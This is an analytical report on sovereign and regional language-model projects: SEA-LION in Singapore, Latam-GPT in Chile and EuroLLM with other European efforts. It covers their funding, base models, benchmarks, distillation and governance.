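Working separately wastes the most effort in that early work. Each team has crawled the web, removed duplicates and filtered out advertisements, presumably from many of the same pages, and has had to find its own specialists. The teams also write their own tests, which makes progress hard to judge. Fanar came first in four of the five parts of its institute's test of Arabic, but on another language test, AraLingBench, it scored 68.7 per cent, against 77.3 for Jais 2 and 74.7 for the much smaller ALLaM.

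Separation also limits what a smaller state can attempt. Abbas and colleagues estimate that training a competitive 27-billion-parameter model from scratch would take between 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If an H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the upper figure comes to

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 GPU-hours.

That is about nine times the compute the institute used for continued pretraining, and it would occupy all 256 of its chips for nearly four months. Three states pooling similar clusters could finish in under six weeks.

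Gulf programmes do share some work through published research. The FanarGuard team took 84 of its questions from a safety test by researchers at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind Jais. A common base model with separate national post-training would extend this sharing much further and still let each government decide what its model says about marriage or blasphemy. Gulf teams have often worked this way, but with base models from Meta or Google.

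## SEA-LION: Singapore's model for Southeast Asia

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of open-weight models that Singapore has been building since 2023 for all of Southeast Asia. The region has nearly 700 million people and more than 1,000 languages, most of which the major models do not support, as Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues point out in *SEA-HELM* (2025). Singapore has only about six million people and does most of its business in English, so SEA-LION is mainly for people in other countries.

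### One state pays and its neighbours contribute

AI Singapore, a national research programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION with funding from the country's National Research Foundation. In December 2023 the government started a S$70 million (US$52 million) programme to build language models, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*. This programme also funds a second model, MERaLiON. The Singaporean minister Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

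Partners outside Singapore mostly supply data and check results. In an interview for Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, the project's head of partnerships, calls linguists and native speakers "culture owners". They contribute text and judge whether the model's answers represent their language and culture accurately. Companies and governments in other countries also help make what Pereira calls "offspring models" for languages with little data. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* reports that the organisation had published over a trillion tokens of text in 13 regional languages and dialects by late 2025.

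These partners decide what to contribute and what to do with the finished model. AI Singapore chooses the base model, the languages, the example answers and the release date. It does not mention giving other governments a vote in its descriptions of the partnership.

The choice of languages suggests that this matters. Every version covers Tamil, an official language of Singapore with few speakers elsewhere in the region except in Malaysia. Khmer and Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, were included in the first version, dropped from the second, restored in the third and missing again from the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen. A shortage of text is part of the reason. For the first model, the team had 2.55 billion tokens of Tamil, 0.97 billion of Khmer and 0.27 billion of Lao. Still, a Cambodian ministry that relied on SEA-LION could not have insisted that the model keep Khmer.

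The main advantage of having one owner is speed. In a little over two years, AI Singapore has used base models from Meta, Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and a group of Swiss public institutions. A consortium of governments would probably have argued for months about whether to build on a Chinese model.

### Why AI Singapore stopped training from scratch

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from scratch. Leslie Teo, who directs its AI products, told Computer Weekly that the team used only non-copyrighted data so that users would not face legal risks. The team could not be sure that Llama 2 was free of copyrighted data, because Meta had not disclosed the model's data sources.

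AI Singapore trained the larger model on 980 billion tokens, which its *sea-lion-7b* lists by source. English web pages made up 58 per cent, Chinese 9 per cent and Southeast Asian languages 13 per cent, about half of that Vietnamese. Teo compared this Southeast Asian share with Llama 2's 0.5 per cent. The team also built its own vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times the size of Llama 2's, to suit the region's scripts.

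The result was a weak model with some regional strengths. On MMLU, an English exam with four options per question, it scored 26.9 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But in tests by researchers mainly from the National University of Singapore, only GPT-4 beat it at reasoning and at translating English into Indonesian. In one demonstration, AI Singapore asked several models in Thai to explain in Indonesian what ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, was. SEA-LION answered correctly. Llama 2 did not recognise ASEAN and replied in English, while a regional model from Alibaba listed Venezuela as a member.

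Cost was one reason to change course. The 7-billion-parameter model occupied 256 chips for 22 days:

256 × 22 × 24 ≈ 135,000 GPU-hours.

For the third version, AI Singapore adapted a 9-billion-parameter Google model in about ten days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 15,000 GPU-hours. These GPUs were newer and faster than those used earlier, so the amount of computation fell by less than the GPU-hours suggest, but the new model was also much better.

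In SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025), Teo says that the team trained the first version from scratch to prove that local data made a difference. It then switched to continued pretraining to cut costs and reduce "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. The second reason is puzzling, since a model trained from scratch has no earlier skills to lose. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in fact found in *SEA-LION* that continued pretraining made Llama worse at following instructions, and they needed several further steps to restore this ability.

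Scale was probably the stronger reason. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a later base for SEA-LION, on 36 trillion tokens, about 37 times as many as Singapore used for its first model. Adapting such models gave AI Singapore far more general ability than it had the resources to develop itself. But it gave up its own vocabulary and dropped its original objection to building on undisclosed data.

### Five suppliers of base models

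| Version | Base model | Continued pretraining | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, 2023 | None | 980 billion tokens from scratch | 9 |
| v2, 2024 | Llama 3, 8B | 48 billion | 4 |
| v3, 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B; Gemma 2, 9B | 200 billion | 9 |
| v4, 2025 | Gemma 3, 27B; Qwen3, 32B | About 100 billion (Qwen version) | 7 (Qwen version) |
| v4.5, May 2026 | Qwen3.6, 27B | None, post-training only | 7 |
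| v4.8, September 2026 | Nvidia Nemotron 3, 30B and 120B | 150 billion and 33.5 billion | At least 11, but no Filipino |

AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B*, the second version, lists only Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese alongside English. For the third version, the team tried different mixtures of text in short runs of 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55 per cent regional languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent code. The English was included partly to preserve the models' existing knowledge.

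Google's Gemma 2 was a better base than Llama because it started with stronger multilingual results. Susanto and colleagues suggest that its large vocabulary helped. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* says the SEA-LION team chose it for its vocabulary, linguistic understanding and performance for its size. The team chose Gemma 3 for the fourth version because it could also handle images, long documents and calls to outside software, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Google's cloud division helped with the training.

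In autumn 2025 AI Singapore released another version 4 model, this one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) cites the base model's support for over 100 languages and its advanced reasoning. TechNode reported that Alibaba gave technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the evaluation. The team trained the model on about 100 billion more tokens in seven regional languages, equal to 0.3 per cent of the text that Qwen3 had already been trained on.

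AI Singapore had already been using Google's models for about a year before the change, and it has since added two more suppliers, adapting the Swiss model Apertus in February 2026 (AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026)) and using Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in September. Teo, borrowing from finance, advises companies to diversify and be ready for uncertainty, and his own programme seems to follow that advice. Many people, however, saw the change as a move from America to China. Fan (2025), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, called it a significant expansion of Chinese open-source AI abroad. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, placed it within a contest between American and Chinese companies in the city.

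Diversification protects Singapore if one supplier stops publishing its models, but adapting each new base model takes work. Version 4.8's English-centred vocabulary splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION vocabulary, according to the technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Text in those languages therefore takes about five times as much computation to process. AI Singapore kept the vocabulary because changing it would have meant altering parts of the trained model. According to the report, training on extra text cannot fully make up for this.

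### What SEA-HELM measures

AI Singapore judges its models mainly by SEA-HELM, a set of tests that its own staff wrote and run, with funding from the same national programme. Susanto and colleagues divide it into five parts: standard language tasks (such as translation and summarising), conversation and instruction-following, grammar, culture, and safety. They involved native speakers throughout, because machine-translated questions often sound unnatural and carry foreign assumptions.

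The scores allow for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

A model that answers 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly therefore scores 60. The leaderboard averages task scores within each skill, then skill scores within each language, and finally the language scores.

The first edition covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and it measured very little about values. Its culture section had 150 prompts about everyday situations in the Philippines. Its safety section tested whether a model could recognise abusive text, which is a different skill from deciding what to refuse. The 2026 edition adds Malay and Burmese, tests cultural reasoning in more languages, and tests whether models can identify culturally inappropriate requests and answers. It does not test how models handle political disputes, and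 it still leaves out Khmer and Lao.

Some of the reported gains look too large. According to Ng and colleagues, the Gemma version of SEA-LION v3 averaged 69.4, which is 14.1 points above the 55.3 for Google's own assistant of the same size. But none of the ten scores in their breakdown rose by more than 10.5 points, and a plain average of the ten rises only from 68.2 to 71.8. The Gemma version did better than Google's model in Vietnamese conversation but worse in Indonesian and Thai. The Llama version gained more, especially in Tamil, where its score on general tasks rose from 15.4 to 43.6.

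The results for version 4.8 are easier to check, because the regional averages match the language scores:

| Language | Nvidia 30B | SEA-LION 30B | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
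| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Regional training helped most in the languages where Nvidia's models were weakest. It hardly changed the smaller model's Indonesian or Thai. Filipino improved even though the team included no dedicated Filipino text in continued pretraining, partly because skills carry over from other languages. The post-training examples did include Filipino. The larger model's cultural scores improved in all seven languages, but the smaller model scored lower in Tamil and Thai than the Nvidia assistant it was compared with.

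These figures show what Singapore added to Nvidia's models, but not whether version 4.8 beats the Qwen version or the best commercial chatbots. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 were the reference models at the top of SEA-HELM. That November, the Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, as Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) announced.

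AI Singapore has reduced the conflict of interest somewhat by publishing its evaluation code and working with Stanford University, whose HELM project inspired the tests. But AI Singapore still chooses the questions and can train its next model with them in mind. OpenThai, a Thai group in a similar position, calls its own *Thai AI Leaderboard* "a well-documented self-evaluation, not an independent audit", which is also a fair description of SEA-HELM.

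### What SEA-LION may inherit from foreign models

AI Singapore used 7.3 million instruction pairs, each an example prompt with an answer, in the main multilingual stage of post-training for SEA-LION version 3. Models from Google and Alibaba generated 5 million of them, covering the regional languages. Alibaba's models were therefore already influencing SEA-LION when its base model came from Meta or Google.

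Later versions depend even more on foreign teacher models. Version 4.5 had no continued pretraining. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, post-training consisted solely of model merging and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The teacher was an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters.

Version 4.8 used a more direct form of distillation, with a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model as the teacher. SEA-LION first writes an answer. At each position in that answer, the teacher gives the probabilities it would assign to the most likely next tokens. Training then reduces the difference between the two models:

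D = Σ p_S(x) · log( p_S(x) / p_T(x) ).

Here p_S(x) is the probability that SEA-LION gives to token x, p_T(x) is the teacher's probability, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token. The prompts are regional, but this part of the training teaches SEA-LION to answer them as Nvidia's model probably would.

AI Singapore averaged its version 4.8 models with Nvidia's own assistants, and it had merged the Llama version of SEA-LION v3 with Meta's assistant in a similar way. Merging restores skills that regional training has damaged, but it can also restore the original developer's refusals and opinions.

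The concern is greatest for models from China, where regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese models often refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the government's position on Taiwan. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea, so inheriting a Chinese model's answers on that subject could be a serious problem for a regional model.

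Experiments on other models show that such behaviour can spread through distillation. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on the output of its own R1 model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched the resulting model for subjects it avoided and found patterns consistent with Chinese censorship. The base model was American, and the behaviour came from R1's output.

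Developers can remove much of this if they try. The American company Perplexity trained a version of R1 to answer censored questions, and Rager and colleagues found that its 70-billion-parameter model resisted their attempts to bring the refusals back. However, a compressed copy of that model, with its weights stored less precisely, again gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's line. This matters for SEA-LION because Alibaba and AI Singapore advertise that the Qwen version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Its 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so people with such laptops have to use a compressed copy.

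Ordinary regional training is less likely to remove inherited opinions than training that targets them. Liu and colleagues' experiments with American survey questions suggest that a base or teacher model from Google, Meta or Nvidia can also pass on its political assumptions, although the best-known cases involve Chinese models.

There appears to be no published test of whether SEA-LION has inherited political refusals or opinions from the models it was built on. Singapore is unusually well placed to run one because it has adapted models from five suppliers to the same region. Researchers could ask the Gemma, Qwen, Apertus and Nemotron versions the same questions about the South China Sea, the Thai monarchy or the Indonesian killings of 1965, then compare their answers with those of the original models. The versions were trained differently, so the comparison would not be perfectly controlled,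 but a refusal that appeared only in Qwen and its SEA-LION version would be strong evidence that it was inherited. The Apertus version would be especially useful because, as EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* explains, the Swiss developers of Apertus let outsiders inspect the original model's training data and code.

AI Singapore leaves many safety decisions to users. On the page for version 4.5, it warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. The model still has whatever behaviour it learned from Alibaba's models, so it is not neutral. In 2026 AI Singapore also released SEA-Guard, a separate model that checks for harmful content. Pereira told Thian that SEA-Guard reflects Southeast Asian values, which can differ from those of large technology companies, but also that views on safety vary from country to country. Singapore's leaders made a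 similar appeal to shared regional values in the "Asian values" debate of the 1990s. A single filter for mostly Muslim Indonesia, the mostly Catholic Philippines and mostly Buddhist Thailand will have to favour some views over others.

### Who uses it, and who built their own

Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is the clearest example of a neighbour adapting SEA-LION for its own use. The telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched it in November 2024, after training SEA-LION further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. Indonesian companies control this version and can change its behaviour without asking Singapore, but they inherit earlier choices by AI Singapore and by the American companies that made the base models underneath SEA-LION.

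Such adaptations are possible because the weights are public, although the licence terms depend on the base model. Ng and colleagues say they released both version 3 models under the permissive MIT licence. AI Singapore's *Llama3.1 8B CPT SEA-LIONv3* lists Meta's licence instead, so users of that base model have to accept conditions set by a US company. Version 4.5 has an MIT licence.

Evidence of wider use comes mostly from AI Singapore and its suppliers. The IT company NCS and the marketing firm Good Bards offer SEA-LION to clients, and 235 teams with nearly 800 members entered a developer competition in 2025. One winner was an Indonesian system that brings AI and lessons to schools without an internet connection. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in promoting the Gemma version, says that millions of people in the region use it.

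Some prominent examples were still at an early stage. Thian writes that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand resolve legal disputes. However, in AI Singapore's account of its late 2025 summit, a consultant for UN Women described a Thai complaints service as a proof of concept that would integrate SEA-LION when it was deployed. Even a successful pilot would not show that workers already rely on the model.

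Other groups in the region built their own models. SCB 10X, part of a Thai banking group, makes Typhoon for Thai. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained PhoGPT from scratch, and Malaysia's YTL launched ILMU in 2025. As in the Gulf, local companies want their own customers and expertise, and governments may not want to depend on a neighbour for something they consider strategic. The regional and national efforts still overlap. The Thai research institute Vistec adapted an early SEA-LION model with Thai data, and SEA-HELM now includes a Thai exam from the Typhoon team.

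Singapore plans to seek closer cooperation when it chairs ASEAN, including shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Those measures could give SEA-LION more text and more users. To turn the project into a regional consortium, Singapore would also have to let other governments help choose the base model, the languages and the rules for post-training.

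## Latam-GPT: a low-budget model with partners across Latin America

Latam-GPT is a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, and universities, libraries and public agencies in about 15 countries have contributed text or expertise. So unlike SEA-LION, it is a regional consortium, although CENIA makes most of the technical decisions.

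CENIA proposed the model in 2023 and at first promised it for mid-2025, as the Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025) reported. President Gabriel Boric presented it in Santiago on 10 February 2026. According to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), the aim was to combat the bias of a US-centred industry.

One cause of that bias is a shortage of text. The project's promoters estimate that Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2 per cent (TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026)). Florez, who led the model's pretraining, describes a second cause in *Latam GPT* (2026). A few common words make up most of any large collection of text, and Latin American names and dialect words appear so rarely in global web collections that a model has little chance to learn them. The team therefore set out to collect regional text.

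### Checking the launch figures

Some figures in press reports differ from those in the project's own documents. The table compares the press figures with those in the science ministry's handover report (MinCiencia, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*) and in a copy of the official model card on Hugging Face.

| | Press reports | Project documents |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | More than 60 institutions | More than 50 in 15 countries (ministry); more than 75 (model card) |
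| Origin of the data | 20 countries and Spain | 20 countries, counting Puerto Rico |
| Parameters | 50 billion, in 2025 | 70 billion |
| Base model | Seldom mentioned | Llama 3.3 (ministry); Llama 3.1 (model card) |
| Text | 8 terabytes | 18 terabytes collected; 297 billion tokens used |
| Budget | About $550,000 | $250,000 from a development bank |

The number of partners depends on what counts as a partner. The ministry lists 41 signed agreements on data and technical work, 30 under negotiation and 7 that have become inactive. Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Peru, Costa Rica and Panama had signed memoranda with Chile by early February 2026. Mexico had signed a letter of intent, and Colombia was due to sign on the day of the launch.

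The 18 terabytes appear to be the raw collection. The ministry says that CENIA processed about 4.5 trillion raw tokens, and a token of Spanish or English takes up roughly four bytes:

4.5 trillion × 4 bytes ≈ 18 terabytes.

By the same arithmetic, the 297 billion tokens the team finally used come to about 1.2 terabytes. Removing duplicates and low-quality text is normal, but it makes the larger figure a poor guide to what the model learned.

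The model card shows that Latam-GPT is based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, since the released file is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. Meta had already trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the new text added only 2 per cent to the total. This is hard to reconcile with the project's description of its model on Hugging Face's *LATAM GPT* page as "built entirely in the region".

The budget figure is roughly right if it covers only direct spending. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* lists about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Florez puts the continued pretraining at about $360,000. That leaves about $190,000, which could not have paid a large team for two years, so the total probably excludes most salaries and any work the partners funded themselves.

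### Who supplied the text, and on what terms

The team's sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Florez also mentions universities and congresses, and says earlier web collections missed many of these sources.

The team's data collection is best documented in Chile, where the science ministry sent more than 20 official letters in 2025 asking public and academic institutions for help. Most of the agencies the ministry lists replied by authorising web scraping, the automatic copying of their websites. These included the education, agriculture and health ministries, the customs service and the treasury. The national heritage service was still negotiating an agreement. The health ministry gave permission only on 19 December 2025, which may have been too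 late for the first version.

These agencies mostly let CENIA copy pages that anyone could already read. Their permission still reduces the legal risk, and MinCiencia reports that previously unpublished material made up a significant share of the text on education, the humanities and the hard sciences. But the collection also includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose authors gave CENIA no permission. The ministry does not state the terms of the 41 agreements, and the promised catalogue of sources had not appeared when CENIA released the model.

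Indigenous languages have fared worst. In June 2025 the country's promotion agency, Marca Chile (2025), called preserving native languages a priority and mentioned pilots with Rapa Nui and Mapudungun. By the launch, Marca Chile (2026) described them as languages to add gradually. In the ministry's breakdown of the computing used to process the data, Spanish accounted for 46.9 per cent, English 28.5, Portuguese 22.1 and computer code 2.6. Those shares add up to 100, allowing for rounding, so Indigenous languages can have had almost none.

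The collection includes text about Indigenous peoples, but the ministry lists the subject as under-represented. According to the model card, the team did not optimise the model for languages other than Spanish, Portuguese and English. Speakers of Quechua or Guarani therefore gain little from the model.

### What CENIA released

The public could not download the model at the February launch. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) dates the weights to 29 May, and CENIA's team announced them on 1 June. The weights came without test scores or a technical report. The team published two sets of test questions and said that the report and the training text would follow soon.

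Chile presented Latam-GPT as a step towards sovereignty, but the model is subject to conditions in Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. Anyone can use the weights commercially under those conditions. Running the model at full precision takes about 140 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, which few schools or town halls have.

Early use was low. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads and a complaint that the model sometimes got stuck repeating the word "assistant". A tiny companion program for scoring text had more downloads, about 1,980. In late October TeleSemana reported that CENIA still had no finished application for companies or the public, though it planned case studies in education, health and public services.

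### What the regional training changed

The language-model researcher vgaraujov published the first independent tests in June 2026, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. All the questions were in Spanish. The table gives scores out of 100 for Latam-GPT, Meta's assistant built on the same base, and a newer Google model less than half their size.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
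|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional facts) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque (regional questions from users) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| EQ-Bench (reasoning about emotions) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 |

CENIA made both regional tests. It generated CHOCLO's questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts, about subjects such as food, wildlife and public figures. CHOCLO has about 105,000 questions, so a lead of 1.9 points is unlikely to be chance, but it is a small gain from training on 297 billion tokens. On Trueque, which had only 500 questions, the lead over Llama amounts to 13 answers and could easily be luck.

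The losses are much larger. vgaraujov suspects catastrophic forgetting, which also troubled SEA-LION's developers, but could not confirm it because CENIA has not released the version from before fine-tuning. Florez provides some of the missing evidence, reporting that the team saw accuracy on the MMLU exam fall from 73 to 63 per cent during continued pretraining. The team then tried mixing science and mathematics text back in and changing the weights by smaller amounts at each step, which protects old knowledge but slows new learning.

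Forgetting may not explain the whole gap. Meta also put far more work into turning its base model into an assistant, and the June tests compare two finished assistants. AI Singapore recovered lost skills by averaging its model's weights with those of Meta's assistant, and CENIA could try the same with little compute.

These tests cover knowledge and reasoning, so they cannot show whether Latam-GPT's opinions are less American than Llama's. Fanar's results showed that a model can contain a lot of knowledge about a culture without reflecting its values.

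### Who decides how the model behaves

CENIA plans to shape the model's behaviour partly through Copuchat, a public chat site that records conversations with users' consent. The ministry says these conversations are used for both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. This method is more open than most regional projects', but volunteers on a chat site are unlikely to represent Latin Americans as a whole. The questions in Trueque also came from Copuchat, so the model may have trained on material much like its own test.

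Florez lists preference optimisation as a planned stage, but the model card describes only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The card leaves out who wrote the fine-tuning examples and whether another model generated some of them. This is a serious omission because Liu and colleagues found that the example answers a model is first trained on have a lasting effect on its opinions.

CENIA's ethics team reviewed 114 documented cases and identified 22 risks, then drafted preliminary guidelines. Neither the ministry's account nor the model card explains how the model should answer politically disputed questions. For example, Bolivia lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war and still wants access to the sea. The model is meant to represent both countries, but a Chilean institution is training it. The model card leaves filters and rules of use to whoever deploys the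 model.

A shared committee was supposed to give the partner countries a say. The ministry planned to form it once four countries had signed. Five had signed by early February 2026, but the ministry left the task to the next government. Partners could decide what text to offer, but CENIA had already chosen the base model and the training method.

### The supercomputer and the change of government

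Chile also meant to end the project's reliance on foreign computing. According to MinCiencia, the preliminary training took place on Amazon's cloud while the University of Tarapacá, in the northern city of Arica, prepared a centre with 96 Nvidia H200 chips, although Marca Chile had said in June 2025 that the model trained at centres such as the university. At the launch, bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that the centre would cost $4.5 million and was expected in the first half of 2026.

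The centre would have made a real difference. Florez estimates that continued pretraining takes six days on 128 of the same chips, so 96 could do it in

6 × 128 / 96 = 8 days.

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric on 11 March 2026. On 6 December, Cooperativa's radio programme *Congreso Futuro* (2026) interviewed a Tarapacá researcher about installing a computing centre in Arica, which it still described as a project. CENIA is one of the partners in a second centre, at the University of Chile in Santiago (Inria). The Santiago centre won a state competition in April 2025 but had received no money when Kast took office. El Mostrador's *Impulsan colaboración para fortalecer el supercómputo y la inteligencia artificial en Coquimbo* (2026) reported that in September 2026 CENIA was also exploring work on high-performance computing with the University of La Serena.

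In October 2026, CENIA signed a two-year memorandum with another American company, Microsoft, which will provide $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, the same amount as CAF's contribution. TeleSemana reports that Latam-GPT already runs on Microsoft's cloud. In La Tercera's *Latam-GPT*, Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Chile's Andrés Bello University, says the model still depends on outside infrastructure, even if it speaks the region's language and solves local problems.

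There is no clear evidence that the new government caused the delay in Arica. The project was running late before Kast took office, and the OECD's *Latam‑GPT* (2026) entry still listed it as active in September. Even so, its political support was fragile. Most of the agreements between governments dated from Boric's last four months, and such memoranda seldom oblige a new minister to spend money. Costa Rica, Peru and Colombia also inaugurated new presidents in 2026.

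The outgoing ministry saw the danger and urged its successor to see the CAF agreement through to its end in 2026 and to monitor CENIA's deliverables during the change of government. Agreements between universities may last longer, since university staff do not change with each election. Such agreements can maintain the supply of data, but they cannot easily make up for the loss of state funding for computers.

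### Does it need to compete?

Critics argue that half a million dollars cannot buy a competitive model. Tech Policy Press contrasts the budget with the billions that American and Chinese companies spend, and warns that those companies could quickly improve their own products for the region. The June tests support this view, since Google's smaller model answered more of the Trueque questions correctly, although Google had not built it specifically for Latin America.

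CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, told Bove (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial*, that the centre does not seek to compete with other initiatives. At the launch, Boric spoke of specialised training, better infrastructure and research networks that had not existed before. The OECD likewise treats the model as one part of a wider effort to build shared datasets, tests and skills.

This defence is reasonable, and some results support it. Researchers in the region have now adapted a 70-billion-parameter model and learned from experience how easily such a model forgets its earlier training. Access Partnership's *Launch of the first open large language model for Latin America* counts 200 specialists among the participants, though it would take several years to see how many stay in the region and train more models.

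The shared data could remain useful for longer than the model. vgaraujov asks whether Latin America needs to train models at all, or should instead collect data that can improve any model. For instance, a developer could have a newer model search the regional collection before answering, which would add local knowledge without making the model forget anything. The CHOCLO and Trueque questions are already public, so anyone can use them to measure a model's knowledge of the region. The training text would be much more useful, but other developers can use it only if CENIA publishes it and its partners' agreements allow that use.

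## European consortia: EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM, EUROPA and EFAI

The European Union has 24 official languages and publishes its laws in all of them, so its members have an unusually strong reason to pool their work on language models. A small group of universities and companies has built EuroLLM, a project with 20 partners is preparing OpenEuroLLM, and the European Commission has chosen an Italian company to lead work on a much larger model, EUROPA. On 2 December 2026, seven governments launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). In the same period, a Latvian company, a group of Swiss public institutions and the Commission's translators each produced a model without a large consortium.

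| Project | Who builds it | Known support | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | Universities and companies, with a small core team | Time on EU supercomputers | Models up to 22 billion parameters, 2024–2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 partners | €20.65 million and over 10 million GPU-hours | Trial models of 2 billion after 13 months |
| EUROPA | Consortium led by Domyn | Resources to train on EU infrastructure | Chosen in June 2026; over 400 billion planned |
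| EFAI | Seven states, the Commission and private partners | Over €1 billion, plus public computing | Due to start in 2027 |
| TildeOpen | One Latvian company | A share of €1 million and 8 million computing hours | 30 billion, 2025 |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Swiss public supercomputer | 8 billion and 70 billion, 2025 |
| EU Institutional LLM | The Commission's translators | The Commission | Adapted Mixtral model, July 2026 |

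Most of the EU projects depend on EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and European governments that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. A university team that can't afford to rent chips can therefore still train a large model, but it has to wait for an allocation. The machines are in Europe, though their AI chips come from the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

### EuroLLM: a small core team using existing collections

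EuroLLM-22B covers the 24 EU languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian. EuroLLM (2025) announced it on 14 December 2025, after smaller versions with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters. In *EuroLLM-22B*, Ramos, Alves and colleagues (2026) list 13 affiliations, including translation companies, universities in Lisbon, Paris and Edinburgh, and Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

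The core team was much smaller than that list. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* names two doctoral students in France, both employed by companies, who worked closely with two researchers in Lisbon. André Martins, a professor in Lisbon, supervised the work there.

The team trained the model from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, a ninth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. It saved time by taking most of the text from collections that other groups had published. The English web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a set chosen for educational value. German, French, Spanish and Italian pages came from another large collection, and pages in the remaining languages came from four others.

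The team also used pairs of translated sentences from sources such as European Parliament debates, EU laws and European Central Bank documents. Few other regions have comparable data, which exists because EU translators have been producing the same texts in many languages for decades. But every pair includes English, so the model had to learn how Czech relates to Portuguese, for example, from Czech-English and Portuguese-English pairs.

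Pretraining had three phases, and the team saved the best text for the later ones. It identified the best web pages with a filter, a small model that scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. To build the filter, the team took English pages that an existing program had scored, translated them into other languages and trained the filter to reproduce the scores. The English program had itself been trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. An American model's ratings of English web pages therefore helped determine which Greek or Estonian pages counted as good.

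Foreign models had much more influence on how EuroLLM behaves. For post-training, Ramos and colleagues started with public collections of questions and had several open models write new answers, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Another model, which the Chinese company Skywork had built on Google's Gemma 2, picked the best answer to each question. The team added more public datasets and ended up with about 10.6 million examples. About 60 per cent were in English, 20 per cent were mathematics, science and code, and 20 per cent were in the other 34 languages. That is an average of

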